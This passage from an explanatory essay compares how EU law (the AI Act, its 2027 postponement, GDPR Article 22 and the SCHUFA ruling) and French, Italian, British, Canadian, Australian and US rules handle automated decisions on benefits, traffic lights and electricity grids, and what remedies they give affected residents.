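| Electricity | AI that looks for anomalies in order to monitor critical functions, such as load distribution or shutdown | AI that forecasts demand to optimize the grid, if other systems handle safety |

On this reading, Kwesiga and colleagues' controller would be high-risk if a European city used it, while Google's Green Light probably would not be, because engineers decide whether to apply its recommendations.

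The distinctions are finer for electricity. The European Commission also excludes from the high-risk group a program that finds anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, which sounds much like the one in the table. It excludes forecasts of grid imbalances too, because their link to any harm is indirect, though it acknowledges that a faulty forecast could affect the grid's stability. The draft does not mention smart charging. A program that rations power among parked cars keeps a cable from overloading, which sounds like a safety function, but its operator could equally call it optimization.

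Even a controller that does adjust the lights may not be covered by the high-risk rules. McCann FitzGerald notes that the operator must be a "critical entity", a body that its government has designated as essential under a separate EU law. Two neighboring cities could run identical software, and only one of them would have to follow the rules. Operators don't have to tell their software suppliers whether they have been designated, so residents may find it hard to learn whether their city has been.

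The draft also addresses accidents rather than fairness. For example, the Commission mentions that a traffic control system can give some road users priority over others to improve traffic flow. The dangers it lists, such as collisions, gridlock and blocked ambulances, come from malfunctions. A system that always made the same neighborhood wait without malfunctioning would not be dangerous in this sense.

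The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July after the draft, could narrow the category further. Its preamble states that a system intended only to optimize performance or make a service more efficient has no safety function. The seller of a signal controller could argue that its product only shortens journeys, while a separate hand-written program prevents conflicting green lights. The argument might not succeed, because the regulation still counts a component as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. If it did succeed, enclosing an opaque optimizer in simple safety limits, which is good engineering, would perversely exempt it from the rules on documentation and oversight.

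The final guidelines could settle this, but the May draft still appears to be the latest version. The consultation closed on July 23, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. That text will still not bind the courts, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

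### The postponement to December 2027

The duties on high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date for all systems in Annex III, including those for benefits, traffic and electricity, to December 2, 2027. According to its preamble, this was because technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published one standard, on quality management.

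The Commission had proposed delaying the duties until some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and until December 2, 2027 at the latest for the systems in Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that Parliament and the member states chose a fixed date instead. Claimants therefore know when the duties will begin, but the duties will no longer begin earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

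The regulation postponed only three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But people may not be able to use it yet, because it covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. An agency could therefore argue that no benefits system will legally be high-risk until December 2027.

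A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which anyone can read today. The reasons for the delay also have little to do with explanations, because an agency doesn't need a European technical standard to tell a claimant why it refused her. The claimant's reading fits the law's purpose better, but a court may well prefer the agency's because it fits the law's structure better. Until a court decides, claimants can cite Article 86 without harming their case, but relying on it alone would be risky. The duty to tell people that AI was involved has also been postponed, so many won't know to ask for an explanation.

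Existing systems have even longer to comply. According to McCann FitzGerald, a system already in use before December 2, 2027 is exempt from the Act unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2, 2030. A welfare agency could run an old model for almost four more years before it had to comply, and a private electricity company might never have to if it never significantly changed its system. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model, so operators have a reason to keep buying old designs.

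### The logic of an automated decision

The GDPR already applies to any automated processing of personal data, including Dana's points table, whether or not the software counts as AI. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of the data the agency holds about her, and Article 16 lets her have mistakes corrected. She can use both rights even if a human official made every decision. These modest rights may be the most useful in European law for a claimant with a false address on file. However, the agency normally has a month to reply, and her rent is due before then.

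People have further rights when decisions are automated. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organization may make them only if a contract requires it, the law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented. Benefit agencies usually rely on legal authorization, and the authorizing law must include suitable safeguards. Under Article 15, a person subject to such a decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

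Agencies used to be able to get around Article 22 easily by having an official approve whatever the software produced. The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. A German woman had been refused a loan after a credit agency, SCHUFA, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it.

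Dana could use the same argument. If staff never question the 7-point threshold, the score is in effect the decision to delay her rent money. AlgoSoc is more cautious. It thinks Article 22 will still not cover many processes that combine human and automated work, including fraud models that select people for officials to investigate. It sees these cases as the main gap Article 86 could fill.

In February 2025 the court explained what "meaningful information" is. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to learn which procedure and principles had actually been applied to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand them. It might be enough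 to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the outcome.

If a company claims that disclosing information would reveal a trade secret, it has to show that information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides. Austria could not let companies refuse disclosure whenever a trade secret was involved.

Under this ruling, it would almost certainly be enough for Dana's agency to give her a breakdown of her points, but publishing its source code would not be enough. A counterfactual might also be enough, even if it mentioned only the landlord's letter. This is a weakness in the ruling, because Dana would then have to find the second address in the copy of her data.

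The ruling also puts some pressure on agencies that use opaque models, because an estimated breakdown may not match the model and so may not describe the principles "actually applied". But an agency can produce accurate counterfactuals for a model that nobody understands, so the GDPR does not require it to choose an interpretable one.

The GDPR gives people little help with traffic and energy systems. A signal controller that counts cars processes no personal data and makes no decision about an identifiable driver. A household can obtain its hourly meter readings because they are personal data, but it cannot obtain the order in which the company would cut off neighborhoods. A driver whose car charges slowly could ask for the data about her session, but she would struggle to show that an hour's delay is as significant as a legal effect.

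The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament and the member states were still negotiating them in August 2026. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, making them somewhat easier to justify in contracts. Another change, which could matter more to claimants, would let organizations refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. An agency might accuse a claimant of such abuse when she asks for her file to challenge a refusal, although finding the false address in it is surely a good reason to ask.

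### Rules that officials can explain

France and Italy go further for decisions by public authorities. In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council approved, on several conditions, a law that let the administration make individual decisions by algorithm alone. The decision must mention the algorithm, and the person must be able to have the decision reviewed by officials who do not rely on the algorithm alone. If the agency cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not use the algorithm as the sole basis for a decision.

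The council also required officials to understand and control the system well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. Officials therefore cannot base such a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without their control and approval.

An agency could still use machine learning if it trained a model, stopped the learning, then tested and approved the fixed version. But its officials would have to explain each result in detail, which they could do for Smart Check's 15 curves but hardly at all for 500 decision trees. French regulations also list what people can ask for, including the data, its sources and the weights that the algorithm applied to their own situation. Dana, for example, would be told in writing that she got 3 points for the second address.

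The ban covers only decisions that software makes alone. An agency can avoid it by having an official sign each decision, and the French rule contains no equivalent of the SCHUFA judgment. The duty to disclose the algorithm's role and weights on request is broader, because it also applies when software only contributed to the decision.

After a school reform in 2015, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign thousands of teachers to posts. Some lost the places they wanted to lower-ranked colleagues and were sent to distant provinces, and nobody could tell them why. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held that an algorithm used by a public authority is an administrative rule, even if a programmer has written it as mathematics. It must therefore be knowable, which means people are entitled to learn who designed it, how it reaches a decision,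 what priorities it follows and which data it uses, in language that connects the formula to the law behind it. A judge must be able to review all of this.

In December 2019 the same court added that an algorithm may not be the only basis for a decision and may not discriminate. It also rejected commercial secrecy as an excuse, because a company that sells software to a public authority for this kind of work accepts the openness that such work requires.

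The Italian reasoning could apply more widely than the French. If an algorithm is an administrative rule, then the formula that sets a city's traffic lights is arguably one too, and administrative rules are supposed to be public. But the teachers could go to court because each had received a particular post, while a driver would first have to persuade a judge that a few seconds' delay at a junction gave her the right to sue.

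### Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organizations can generally make significant decisions by software alone, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. These safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. The Department for Work and Pensions says a person always makes the final decision after its fraud model flags a claim, and if that person's involvement is meaningful, the claimant has none of these rights.

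British government departments must publish records of algorithms that significantly influence decisions about the public. This requirement is government policy rather than statute, and it does not bind electricity companies or the local councils that run most traffic lights.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete a published questionnaire before launching a system that makes or supports decisions about people. The questionnaire assigns the system one of four impact levels. Requirements increase with the level, and at the two highest a human must make the final decision. When a department refuses someone something, it must explain the system's role, the criteria the system applied and the main factors behind the result, and tell the person how to challenge it.

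The directive covers hand-written rules as well as learned models and requires departments to test for bias before launch. Of these national rules, it is the most complete for benefits, but it has almost no effect on traffic or electricity, which in Canada are mainly the responsibility of cities and provinces.

From December 10, 2026, Australian federal agencies and larger companies will have to disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people, or to do something substantially and directly related to making them. They must list the kinds of information and decisions involved. The term "computer program" is broad enough to include Robodebt.

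The new rules would have done little for Ravi, the man with six months' work and six months' benefit. The department could have complied by stating, truthfully, that it used income data from the tax office to make decisions about overpayments. He would not have learned that it divided his annual income by 26, and the rules do not entitle him to ask. They also do not create a right to human review, although Australians can already seek reasons and appeal under other laws. The federal privacy law generally does not cover state road authorities, so the rules will not affect Sydney's traffic lights.

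One of the strongest protections in the United States dates from 1970, when the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. Federal Medicaid regulations apply the same principle to health care. Before a state reduces someone's services, it must usually give at least ten days' written notice with the specific reasons and the regulation it relies on. If the person asks for a hearing before the change takes effect, the services generally continue until there is a decision, though the state may try to recover their cost if the person loses.

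These regulations apply equally to decisions made by a caseworker, a spreadsheet or a neural network. Recipients in Arkansas and Idaho still had to go to court to enforce their rights to notice and due process. But of all the rules discussed here, only these expressly require help to continue during a dispute, which is what Dana needs most. A household with a locked thermostat has no comparable federal right.

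### Notices and redesigns

Operators can satisfy some of these rules by adding a page to a website, but others would require them to change the software or how staff work. The table gives a judgment for each rule.

| Rule | Reaches traffic and energy settings? | What the operator has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Australian privacy duties | No | A privacy policy |
| AI Act, registration | Only in national registers | A form |
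| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Letters, and records good enough to write them from |
| GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | Rarely | Records of each decision, and a way to test altered data |
| British safeguards | Rarely | Staff who can reconsider a decision |
| US Medicaid rules | No | Notices, hearings and the date on which cuts take effect |
| Canadian directive | No | Testing before launch, explanations, and sometimes who decides |
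| Italian knowability | Possibly | Documentation and contracts with suppliers |
| French rule on sole reliance | No | The model itself, if officials cannot explain it |
| AI Act, design duties | Some safety components | Logs, controls and outputs that staff can interpret |

The duties in the last row have the widest technical effect. From December 2027, suppliers must build high-risk systems that log what they do and allow operators to interpret their output, supervise them and step in. These duties apply to a traffic controller that counts as a safety component, and a supplier cannot meet them with a notice. However, they make the system understandable to the city's engineers, not to the people waiting at the lights. Suppliers may still use a neural network if it comes with adequate tools for interpreting its output.

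Only the French rule comes close to requiring an interpretable model, and an agency can avoid it by adding an official to the process. Most of these laws have some form of that loophole. It encourages agencies to put a person at the end of the process when making the process understandable would often do more good. A claimant may lose her rights because a caseworker approved her score, even if that caseworker approves 200 scores a day and gives hers no real review. The SCHUFA ruling is the best answer so far, because its test is how much the decision-maker relied on the score.

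Rules can require a lot of a state without requiring changes to the model. To continue services during a dispute, a state has to change its payment software, hire hearing officers and accept that some people will receive help they turn out not to be entitled to. Keeping services during a dispute would help Dana more than being able to understand the model but losing services in the meantime.

None of these laws helps residents with a system setting, but they can use freedom-of-information law, as Civio did for BOSCO, to ask a city for its signal plans, the weights in its scoring formula or the average wait on each street. The city may have to hand over existing documents, but it usually doesn't have to measure anything new, and private electricity companies are often exempt from freedom-of-information law. A resident who learns from the documents that the controller gives pedestrians no weight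 can take them to a newspaper or a council member, but in most places the city has no legal duty to hold a hearing.
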